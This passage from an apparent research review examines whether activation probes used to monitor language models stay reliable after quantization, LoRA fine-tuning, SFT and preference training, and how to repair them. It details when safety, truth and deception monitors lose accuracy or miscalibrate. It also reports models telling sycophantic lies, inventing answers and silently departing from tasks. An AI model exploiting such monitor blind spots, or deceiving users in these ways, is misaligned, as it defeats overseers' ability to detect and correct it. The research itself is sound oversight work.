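Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization: INT8 (8-bit), NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for safety and for removing private data from text. Three more were merged versions of those adapters, and the last was a QLoRA safety adapter. Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained it five times, each time on a different random subset of the training examples.

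Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subset is one cell, so the plan had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 needed GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions of Gemma, which were not publicly available.

For each cell, Duan measured the frozen probe's AUROC on the same held-out examples before and after the update:

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{after}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{before}}.$$

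A *big drop* is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more. An *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Duan counted a cell only if its probe started at 0.75 or higher, and all 2,520 did. Duan set these criteria before the full run.

| Update | Cells | Median ΔAUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
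| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

In total, 16 of the 840 quantization cells had a big drop and none failed operationally. With any cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantization cells had one, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuning family. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, as expected.

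The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests, because the cells come from only 21 updated models. Six of these are merged copies of others, so the fine-tuning results depend on eight separately trained adapters. Duan's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, the median ΔAUC varied by up to 0.024, about two-thirds of the typical fall of 0.037. Still, quantization did much less damage than fine-tuning in both models.

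The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is weaker because the QLoRA cells all used a safety adapter, while the LoRA cells averaged over safety, privacy and general instructions. Duan concludes that quantization becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning, but the higher rate for QLoRA could partly reflect this difference in training data.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did:

| Monitor | AUROC before (median) | Median ΔAUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Big drops | Operational failures |
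|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures combine quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization caused only 16 big drops in total, so at least 82% of the privacy monitor's fine-tuning cells must have had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal monitor's.

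Duan suggests that private data is a narrow, surface-level property that a model may store in directions where its activations vary little, and that fine-tuning can easily disturb these directions. Some of the adapters also trained the models to handle private data differently. The privacy probes started much closer to 0.70 than the others, which helps explain their high rate of operational failure. The refusal monitor, however, stayed fairly stable even though some adapters trained the models on safety and refusals, so a monitor can survive training on the behavior it monitors.

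In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan compared probes that read the prompt with probes that read the model's response. The prompt probes lost 0.030 of AUROC and the response probes lost 0.082. This check may matter more for deception probes, because many of them read the response.

### Other tests of fine-tuned models

Shire and Kim found much smaller drops in AUROC. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B with LoRA on three datasets, for 25, 100 and 400 steps each, and applied a frozen probe for harmful prompts. The median change in AUROC over the nine runs was about −0.009, and the probe did not count as stale by Duan's criteria in any of them.

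Shire and Kim could not explain the difference, because the two studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Shire and Kim report results at the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan pools six fixed layers, including some that a developer might never choose. When Shire and Kim tested released updates, most of them from a base model to its chat version, AUROC barely changed at the chosen layer but fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

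The probes' decision thresholds degraded far more. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts flagged about a fifth of them. For all three datasets, thresholds were furthest off after 25 steps, so longer training did not make them worse.

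Shire and Kim's measurements help explain the difference between the datasets. At the layer they chose for the probe, the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction in both cases. After 25 steps, the cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was 0.041 for the safety data and −0.001 for Alpaca. The shifts were about 51 and 29 units long, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single activation entry, so the movement along the probe's direction was roughly 2.1 units for the safety data and 0.04 for Alpaca. A long shift can therefore move a threshold a long way even if it tilts only slightly toward the probe's direction. Shire and Kim trained each combination only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

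Refusal monitors may be less stable than Duan's results suggest. Like Duan, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used XSTest and tested Qwen2.5-7B, among other models, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. After they fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals, standard probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, whereas Duan's refusal monitor had a median loss of half a point. So the broad contrast between quantization and fine-tuning looks more dependable than Duan's ranking of the monitors.

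Das and Fioretto (2026) found a broadly similar pattern in *NEUROFILTER*, where they trained probes to recognise when someone asks an AI agent for information that would be inappropriate to share with that person. For example, an insurance agent may ask for a patient's policy details, but not the rest of the medical history. When they applied probes trained on the base model Qwen 2.5 7B to its chat version without retraining, accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. Results were similar for a coding version of the model and for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. They recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning because it takes little compute.

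Das and Fioretto also tested Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct in NF4, 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Probe accuracy exceeded 90% at all but the earliest layers and reached 100% in the middle layers at every precision. They do not say whether they used one probe across the three versions or trained a separate one for each, so this may not be a test of frozen probes. The task was also easy, so a small loss from quantization might not show up. The 16,000 examples combined only 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles, and the test examples probably included prompts that had appeared in training with other profiles.

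### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes labelled examples and computing time, so Duan tried to predict the losses in advance. The predictors used the model, monitor, update and layer, the probe's performance before the update, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' average activations. They used no data from the updated model's activations.

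Past averages predict much of the variation. If LoRA usually damages the privacy monitor at layer 12, it will probably do so again. Duan therefore compared standard machine-learning methods, such as random forests, with the best of eight lookup tables of average losses. In each test, the predictor had to rank losses for something missing from its training data. Duan scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

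| Missing from the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan defined success in advance as an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictors met that threshold in three. If a developer had time to recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them with the learned predictor instead of the lookup table would increase the share of big drops caught by up to 38 percentage points.

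The improvement is smallest for unfamiliar monitors, where it barely passed Duan's margin, and for unfamiliar models, where it fell short. These are the cases where a developer of a new honesty probe would most need it. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict for the other. Duan recommends using the predictions only to decide which probes to check first, not as a replacement for checking them.

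### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining typically recovered nearly all of the AUROC that Duan's frozen probes had lost, but it requires labelled examples. Duan's less demanding repair, label-free realignment, requires only some ordinary prompts and access to both versions of the model.

The developer runs the same prompts through both versions and records a pair of activations for each: $h_i$ from the old model and $h'_i$ from the new one. They then fit a matrix $A$ that converts new activations into old ones as accurately as possible, for instance by minimising

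$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i - h_i \rVert^2 .$$

After that, we can apply the old probe to converted activations from the new model, which gives the score $s = w \cdot (A h') + b$. Since $w \cdot (Ah')$ equals $(A^{\top} w) \cdot h'$, this is the same as giving the probe new weights, $A^{\top} w$, without using any labels. The matrix $A$ can undo an update that only rotated the activations, but no choice of $A$ can recover the distinction if the update erased it.

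Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, using separate prompts to fit $A$. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment fixed the other 111, so Duan never had to try more demanding options, such as adjusting scores or retraining with labels. To check whether an arbitrary matrix would also work, Duan tried random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes much worse.

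The success criterion was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and recovered to 0.71 would have passed. But the reported recoveries were much better. The best label-free repairs returned the privacy monitor to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the monitor for harmful requests to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

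Realignment does not reliably fix the decision threshold. Shire and Kim tried two versions on their harmful-prompt probes. Ridge regression penalises large entries in $A$, while Procrustes alignment allows $A$ only to rotate or reflect the activations. AUROC was fine before and after the repair. But with ridge regression, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, nine of which were LoRA runs. With Procrustes alignment, it did so in 13 of the 27. A plausible reason for the difference is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, which changes the spread of the scores, whereas a rotation preserves distances. A developer who realigns a probe with either method should measure the false positive rate again.

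An even simpler repair is to update the average and standard deviation that a probe uses to standardise each activation entry. Shire and Kim found that this worked fairly well when they recalculated both on an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts, like the probe's training data. When they used simulated traffic with 1% harmful prompts instead, the false positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. This is expected, because the average activation lies halfway between the two classes in the training data but close to the benign class in normal traffic. Treating the traffic average as the halfway point makes benign prompts look more harmful than they are.

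Bakker and Louizos tried to design probes that would withstand model updates. Their probes use the angles between an activation and the activations of several hundred fixed reference examples, rather than the activation itself. After an update, the developer runs the reference examples through the new model, which requires no labels. Rotating the whole activation space leaves these angles unchanged, so it would not affect the probe. These probes lost less accuracy than standard ones after model updates.

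These studies have not tested label-free realignment on honesty probes, and there is reason to expect it to be harder there. A harmful prompt is still harmful after the model changes, so it makes sense to map its new activation onto its old one. But fine-tuning may lead a model to believe a false claim, or to lie in a situation where it used to be honest, and then the old and new activations *should* differ. A matrix fitted on such examples would partly hide the change that the probe is supposed to detect.

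### Why does quantization do less damage?

Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and doing so usually preserves its activations too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so it need not preserve the activations. Duan offers this as an interpretation, since the benchmark measured where probes fail but did not test the cause.

A probe can break even if the model's outputs are preserved, because a model can produce the same outputs from very different activations. If a developer rotates the residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the outputs stay the same but a frozen probe points in the wrong direction. Some quantization methods, such as QuaRot, do this because rotated activations are easier to round. Duan's benchmark did not include these methods. A frozen probe would probably fail on such a model, but the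 developer knows the rotation and could apply it to the probe.

Quantization can also change a model's behavior. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines models that had picked up a hidden preference from training on another model's outputs. Quantizing them to 8 bits changed nothing, but at 4 bits the preference shifted while the models remained fluent. At 3 bits the original model's answers got worse, and at 2 bits it broke down. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that a quantized model can have the same accuracy as the original while getting different questions right. Duan's frozen probes still worked after 4-bit quantization, which suggests that a probe can keep working despite modest changes in the model's behavior.

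The size and direction of the change in activations are probably a better explanation. *DECK* (2026) compared the NF4 and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on identical text and found that their last-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 differ by 20% of that length. This model's activations have 4,096 entries, so if the error pointed in a random direction, typically only about 1/64 of it ($1/\sqrt{4096}$) would fall along the probe. The probe's score would then change by about 0.3% of the activation's length.

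Whether 0.3% is small enough depends on how far apart the probe's two classes are, which the cosine does not measure. But the calculation suggests why rounding is less dangerous than training. There is no particular reason for rounding errors to line up with a safety probe. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the Alpaca shift had no notable alignment with the probe, while the shift from safety training had about three times the average alignment of a random direction. Differences in alignment would also explain why some fine-tuning is nearly harmless to a probe. Testing this idea would require comparing rounding and training that move the activations equally far, which none of these studies does.

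A small rounding error could still disturb a threshold, even though AUROC is safe under quantization. The error matrix $E$ is the same for every prompt, so similar prompts may shift in similar ways. Duan did not measure the false positive rate at a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim did not test quantization, but they cite a study of compressed models in which a frozen harmful-prompt probe flagged fewer prompts after pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

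### Truth probes in quantized models

Duan's monitors all classify the prompt. Whether a request is harmful or a text contains private data doesn't depend on the model, whereas an honesty probe tries to detect what the model believes or intends. Studies of truth in quantized models provide evidence closer to honesty.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It gave models simple true and false statements on six topics, such as which country a city is in, and asked them to answer "True" or "False". It also tested negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

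Quantizing to 4 bits usually had little effect on the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the plain statements was 97.2% at 16 bits, and 95.1% and 96.8% in two 4-bit versions. Exceptions included a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on "and" statements fell from 91.8% to 73.7%. Two 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 85.1% and 68.5% on the plain statements, although a 2-bit version of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 97.2%.

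Fu and colleagues then trained truth probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ version, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. The probes read the residual stream at the last token before the answer. In both versions, accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper layers, even when the prompt told the model to lie and it gave false answers. However, quantization somewhat reduced the separation between true and false statements, measured as the ratio of the variation between the two groups to the variation within each group. This ratio was highest in the original model.

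The experiment shows that 4-bit quantization left the truth signal largely intact, but it doesn't show that a probe trained before quantization would still work. Fu and colleagues trained each probe on activations from the model they tested it on, and they do not report applying a 16-bit probe to the 4-bit version. Their results would therefore have been the same even if quantization had rotated the direction that represents truth. The statements were also so easy to classify that a small loss in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

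Probes on quantized models are less accurate on harder questions but still useful. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on NF4 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each example paired a question or prompt with a true or false answer from a public dataset. The best layer's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.915 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on questions where the prompt included the relevant facts. Aiersilan did not test the 16-bit models, so the results cannot show how much quantization reduced AUROC. Picking the best layer also inflates the figures somewhat, particularly as each test set had only about 80 examples.

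*DECK* makes the comparison missing from Aiersilan's study, using probes that judge whether the model's own answer is correct. A probe trained on the 16-bit activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reproduced the result of one trained on the NF4 activations. Both were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.70 to 0.74 on new trivia answers across the layers tested. Again, each probe was trained separately, rather than one being carried over to a quantized model.

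There is less evidence about deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes training models on human preferences with help from a lie detector. Llama 70B had the same rate of undetected deception, within the margin of error, whether the researchers trained it on a 4-bit or a 16-bit base. This is some evidence that QLoRA need not make lies harder to detect than LoRA does, but the experiment did not test a frozen probe.

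Two separate findings support trusting a frozen honesty probe after quantization. Researchers can still read truth from 4-bit models by training a new probe, and frozen probes for other properties keep nearly all of their AUROC. Nobody in these studies fitted an honesty probe at 16 bits and ran it unchanged on the 4-bit model, although this would take little more than a second pass over the test examples.

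## Do supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences make probes fail?

Turning a base model into a chat assistant seems to change the model's answers more than what a probe can read from its activations. Truth probes fitted on a base model often still work on the assistant, at least at a well-chosen layer. They do worse in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Most of this evidence compares a base model with the finished assistant, so it doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

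### What each stage rewards

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. SFT then trains it on example conversations. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the response. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the example's wording, so truth matters only to the extent that the examples are true.

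Preference training usually starts from the SFT model. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which response they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt and minimises

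$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the SFT model. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. If raters prefer a false answer to a true one, training makes the false answer more likely.

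None of these objectives includes a term for the activations, so training could change what the model represents, or it could leave the representations mostly unchanged and change how the model uses them to produce answers. A refit probe tests only the representations, while the model's answers also depend on how it uses them.

### Probes and answers in six model families

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes on six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with the models' answers, before and after post-training. The comparison covers whether a statement is true, whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a hotel review is genuine, though only the first of these judgments concerns truth.

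For the truth judgments, Laubrock used the same plain prompt to ask the base model and the final model whether each statement was true or false. The answer score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over both orders of the two options. Laubrock then calculated the AUROC of this score for separating true statements from false ones and converted it to d′, the sensitivity measure from the earlier worked example. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. With 748 true and 748 false statements, d′ cannot exceed 4.54, which corresponds to a nearly perfect ranking.

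Laubrock also fitted a new linear probe to each checkpoint, using activations at the last token of the prompt, two-thirds of the way up the network. One set of statements contained negated claims about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Another covered varied facts without negation. Each cell below gives d′ for the base model, then the final model.

| Model | Negated: probe | Negated: answers | Varied facts: probe | Varied facts: answers |
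|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |

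On negated statements, the probes scored at the ceiling in all six base models and stayed at or near it after further training. The AUROC of the models' answers changed far more, rising from 0.71 to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and from 0.27, well below chance, to the ceiling in Apertus. Both base models answered "False" to almost everything, but that bias alone can't explain a below-chance AUROC, because it lowers the preference for "True" equally for every statement. The Apertus base model leaned more toward "True" on false statements than on true ones, even though a probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

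The Gemma results follow the same pattern but are less certain, because the base models put only 18 to 32% of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

Post-training had less room to improve answers about the varied facts. Judging them requires only recalling the fact, and the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate as a probe. Post-training helped most where the model represented the truth but didn't use it in its answers.

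OLMo 3 is an exception, as its probe's d′ on the varied facts fell from 1.89 to 1.64 (an AUROC of about 0.91 to 0.88). Laubrock had refitted the probe, so a rotation of the truth direction can't explain the drop. The signal became weaker at that layer, though it may have stayed as strong at another. The model's answers declined by a similar amount, mostly by the end of SFT, which suggests that the model itself became a little worse at this task. Some of the probe's drop could be noise, since it is small and the other five probes changed by up to 0.14 in either direction.

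### Post-training can change what a probe generalises to

Post-training can also make a probe work better on negated statements. At each checkpoint of OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock fitted a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones.

In the base models, this probe tended to score true negated statements as false, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. Laubrock suggests that the probe detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". A simple statement is true whenever the city and country match, but "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true because they don't. The probe would then have learned a property that coincided with truth in its training data, as Jayabahu's probe did in the game with allies and rivals.

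After SFT, probes built in the same way had the right sign, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Their AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 and 0.16 before SFT. SFT had changed the model so that fitting a probe to simple statements now produced a direction that also worked for negation. Laubrock fitted these probes separately to each checkpoint, so the result doesn't show whether the base model's own probe would have improved. But a developer who abandons a training set because it produces a bad probe on the base model may be doing so too early.

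Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Ying and colleagues, whose probes for other kinds of truth transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, repeated the test on base models. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, compared with 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers again trained separate probes for the base and chat models. They conclude that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods.

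It makes sense that the two results differ. SFT data contains many questions that require a model to understand "not", and Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false in the data used for OLMo 2. Sycophantic lies, by contrast, depend on how an assistant treats a user, which post-training deliberately changes. This explanation is speculative because neither study traced its result to particular training examples.

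### Why the probe's position matters

To see whether the old direction still works, Laubrock trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on another. The *transfer deficit* is how much lower a transferred probe's d′ is than that of a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint, averaged over transfers in both directions between the base and final models.

The comparison of token positions used probes for authorship, not truth. The prompt contained a text, then a question about who wrote it, then a cue for the answer. One set of probes read the average activation over the text's tokens, and another read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

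At the text tokens, the average deficit did not exceed 0.15 at any depth. This result looks better than it is because many of the probes already had the maximum score, so a slightly worse direction could still separate the texts perfectly. The short chat messages were the hardest to classify, so they are the best test. On these messages, the largest deficit in any model was 0.16, for probes whose d′ within one checkpoint was between 1.30 and 2.48.

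At the last token, the deficit grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 for authorship and 0.5 to 1.1 for truth and hotel reviews. OLMo 2 was an exception on negated statements, with no deficit in the upper layers. For a probe with a d′ of 3, a loss of 0.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.96, and a loss of 1.9 lowers it to 0.78.

Refitting did not always recover the whole loss. In four of the six families, probes fitted to the final model at the last position did worse than probes fitted to the base model on at least one set of texts. The largest fall in d′ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries. In those four families, post-training seems to have both rotated and weakened the signal.

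The pattern follows from how a language model processes a prompt. Activations at the text tokens can't depend on a question that comes later, and later positions may use them for many different tasks. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation at the last token, and SFT and preference training change how it answers. In the upper layers, much of that activation probably represents the answer rather than the text.

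Probes may lose more in real deployments than these deficits suggest. Laubrock rescaled each checkpoint's activations using that checkpoint's own averages and standard deviations, so the test measured only whether the probe's direction still worked. A developer who reuses the whole probe unchanged would also keep the old scaling, which could ruin the threshold, as happened in Shire and Kim's tests.

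Reading the text tokens isn't a complete solution for honesty probes. A monitor for the model's own lies usually reads tokens in the response, where the model is also choosing what to write next. In this respect, response tokens are more like the last token of the prompt than the text before it. Duan's response probes, which monitored properties other than honesty, lost more accuracy than the prompt probes.

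### When the representation of the text changes too

Post-training can change how a model represents the text it reads, as well as how it answers. Laubrock used *activation patching*, which copies internal states from one checkpoint into another, to locate the improvement on negated statements. The researcher runs a prompt through the SFT model and records its residual stream at one layer, then runs the same prompt through the base model with those activations inserted at certain tokens. If the base model's answers improve, the inserted activations carry some of what SFT changed.

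On 100 pairs of negated statements, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 0.34, and the SFT model's had a d′ of 3.09. Copying the SFT model's layer 12 activations into the base model, only for the statement's tokens, raised the base model's d′ to 2.59, which closed 82% of the gap. All later layers were still the base model's, so the base model could use a well-represented negation when it had one. By layer 20, the same copying had no effect because the tokens after the statement now carried the difference.

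In Apertus, by contrast, copying the statement tokens transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while copying the tokens after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Copying the statement tokens transferred at most 19% in one Gemma model and 45% in the other.

SFT therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the negated statements as well as how it answered. The change remained when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so it did not arise simply because the question was already in context when the model processed the statement. For authorship, however, exchanging the text tokens in OLMo 2 made almost no difference at any layer. The low transfer deficit for authorship probes at the text tokens may not hold for truth probes. There is no direct test of this because Laubrock stored truth activations only at the last token.

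### Fine-tuning on the question that a probe answers

Laubrock's comparisons between published checkpoints can't identify which part of training affected the probes. A separate experiment gives better evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 questions asking whether a German news text came from a human or an AI. The answer labels were correct in one version and random in another.

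The extra questions made up less than a tenth of the examples, but they had a large effect on how well probes transferred at the last token. These are the average deficits in d′ in the upper third of the network:

| Fine-tuning data | Newspaper texts | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Plus questions with random labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Plus questions with correct labels | 2.09 | 1.19 |

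At the text tokens, the deficit was at most 0.02 except in one case, where it was 0.15. Refit probes at the last token also worked about as well as before, with a d′ on newspaper texts of 2.93 to 3.14 after fine-tuning, compared with 3.14 in the base model. So in this experiment, the information was still present after fine-tuning, but in a different direction.

Fine-tuning the model on the same judgment that the probe makes damaged transfer the most, even though it taught the model to answer correctly. Fine-tuning on random labels also damaged transfer considerably, but barely improved the answers. If the same holds for honesty, a truth probe at the last token may become less reliable after a developer trains the model to judge statements or to answer questions about its own honesty. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered only authorship in a single base model.

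The experiment also shows that a model's answers can go wrong while a probe keeps working. Training on correctly labelled news made the model's answers about chat messages worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI-written news mean something different in chats. A probe fitted to chat activations still had a d′ of 1.32. The fine-tuned model's answers agreed closely with a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 300 chats. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to use a signal it already represented, which it then applied to texts where that signal was misleading.

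### Truth probes that carried over

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, provide more direct evidence on frozen truth probes. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT version trained on the public Tülu 3 data, and Meta's own Instruct version. For each model, they fitted a mass-mean probe on the last token of a prompt with four worked examples, at the layer where truth seemed most strongly represented. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

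Probes from the base model worked about as well on the later models as those models' own probes. Across the six test sets, their accuracy ranged from 0.4 points worse to 2.2 points better on the SFT model, and from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better on the Instruct model. Adding the base model's truth direction to the later models' activations also shifted their answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as much as adding their own directions did. Results on Mistral-7B were similar.

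This seems to conflict with the deficits Laubrock found at the last token. The results probably differ in part because Du and colleagues used a single layer chosen for its truth signal, whereas Laubrock found the largest losses in the upper third of the network. The worked examples in Du's prompts may also have made the base model process the question more like the later models do. A developer who wants a truth probe to survive post-training should probably avoid the top layers, but no experiment has tested these explanations by varying only the layer and the prompt.

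The refusal direction did not carry over from the base model in the same way. Du and colleagues looked for a direction in each model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then removed each direction from the Instruct model's activations. Removing the Instruct model's own direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. The base model refused just 21% of these requests, so post-training had to create much of the behavior.

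Deception could follow either pattern. A model can learn to recognize false statements in pretraining, as with the truth direction, but when and how an assistant misleads a user may depend heavily on post-training, as refusal does. Du and colleagues did not test a deception probe, and success with simple facts is not enough to assume that a deception probe would still work after post-training.

### Models that stop admitting what they don't know

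SFT can also damage honest behavior without damaging a probe. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Afterwards, the model more often invented answers to questions it should have declined.

The researchers then trained probes to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They could therefore still identify the questions on which the model should have admitted ignorance.

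Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but could no longer express them. Two other results fit this explanation. The model recovered much of its honesty after only 60 training steps on examples of "I don't know" answers. The researchers also restored selected neurons to their earlier weights, with small corrections, which raised the model's score from 35.5 to 71.9 for spotting questions about things that don't exist and barely changed its accuracy on HotpotQA.

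The probe result is the strongest of the three, because restoring old weights could repair a damaged representation as well as a damaged readout, and a model might relearn a distinction in 60 steps. But even the probe may not have been detecting self-knowledge. The unanswerable questions in its test set rest on false premises, so a probe could recognise them from the question itself, much as Duan's probes recognised harmful requests. It would then keep working after fine-tuning without showing whether the model was aware of its own ignorance.

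### What preference training adds

These probe experiments don't isolate preference training. Laubrock compares truth probes in base and final models, as do Ying and colleagues. Du and colleagues include an SFT model, but Meta didn't build its Instruct model from it, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of preference training. Shi and colleagues do isolate SFT, but they start from a model that had already been through preference training.

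Some developers publish a checkpoint after every training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. In OLMo 2, the d′ for answers about who wrote the textbook summaries fell from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT, then changed little, to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after the last stage. Laubrock found that most of the clear changes in authorship answers, in this and other models, occurred during SFT. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct, whose d′ on chat messages fell only during DPO, from −0.09 to −0.30. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that their probes for information in the prompt changed mainly during SFT in OLMo 2.

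Preference training has larger effects on some other kinds of behavior. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how much post-training leads models to silently depart from their assigned task. In a controlled training run, SFT added 8.7 percentage points to this measure and DPO added another 11.5. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), SFT raised the rate of confident errors in one family of models from 0.28% to 1.16%, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it further. Neither study used a probe, but both suggest that developers can't treat preference training as a minor step after SFT.

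*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of belief and assertion before and after RLHF. The models act as shopping assistants for users who want a product with a certain feature. The assistant is privately told whether the cheapest product has the feature, though in some cases this is left unspecified. The RLHF reward encouraged immediate user satisfaction.

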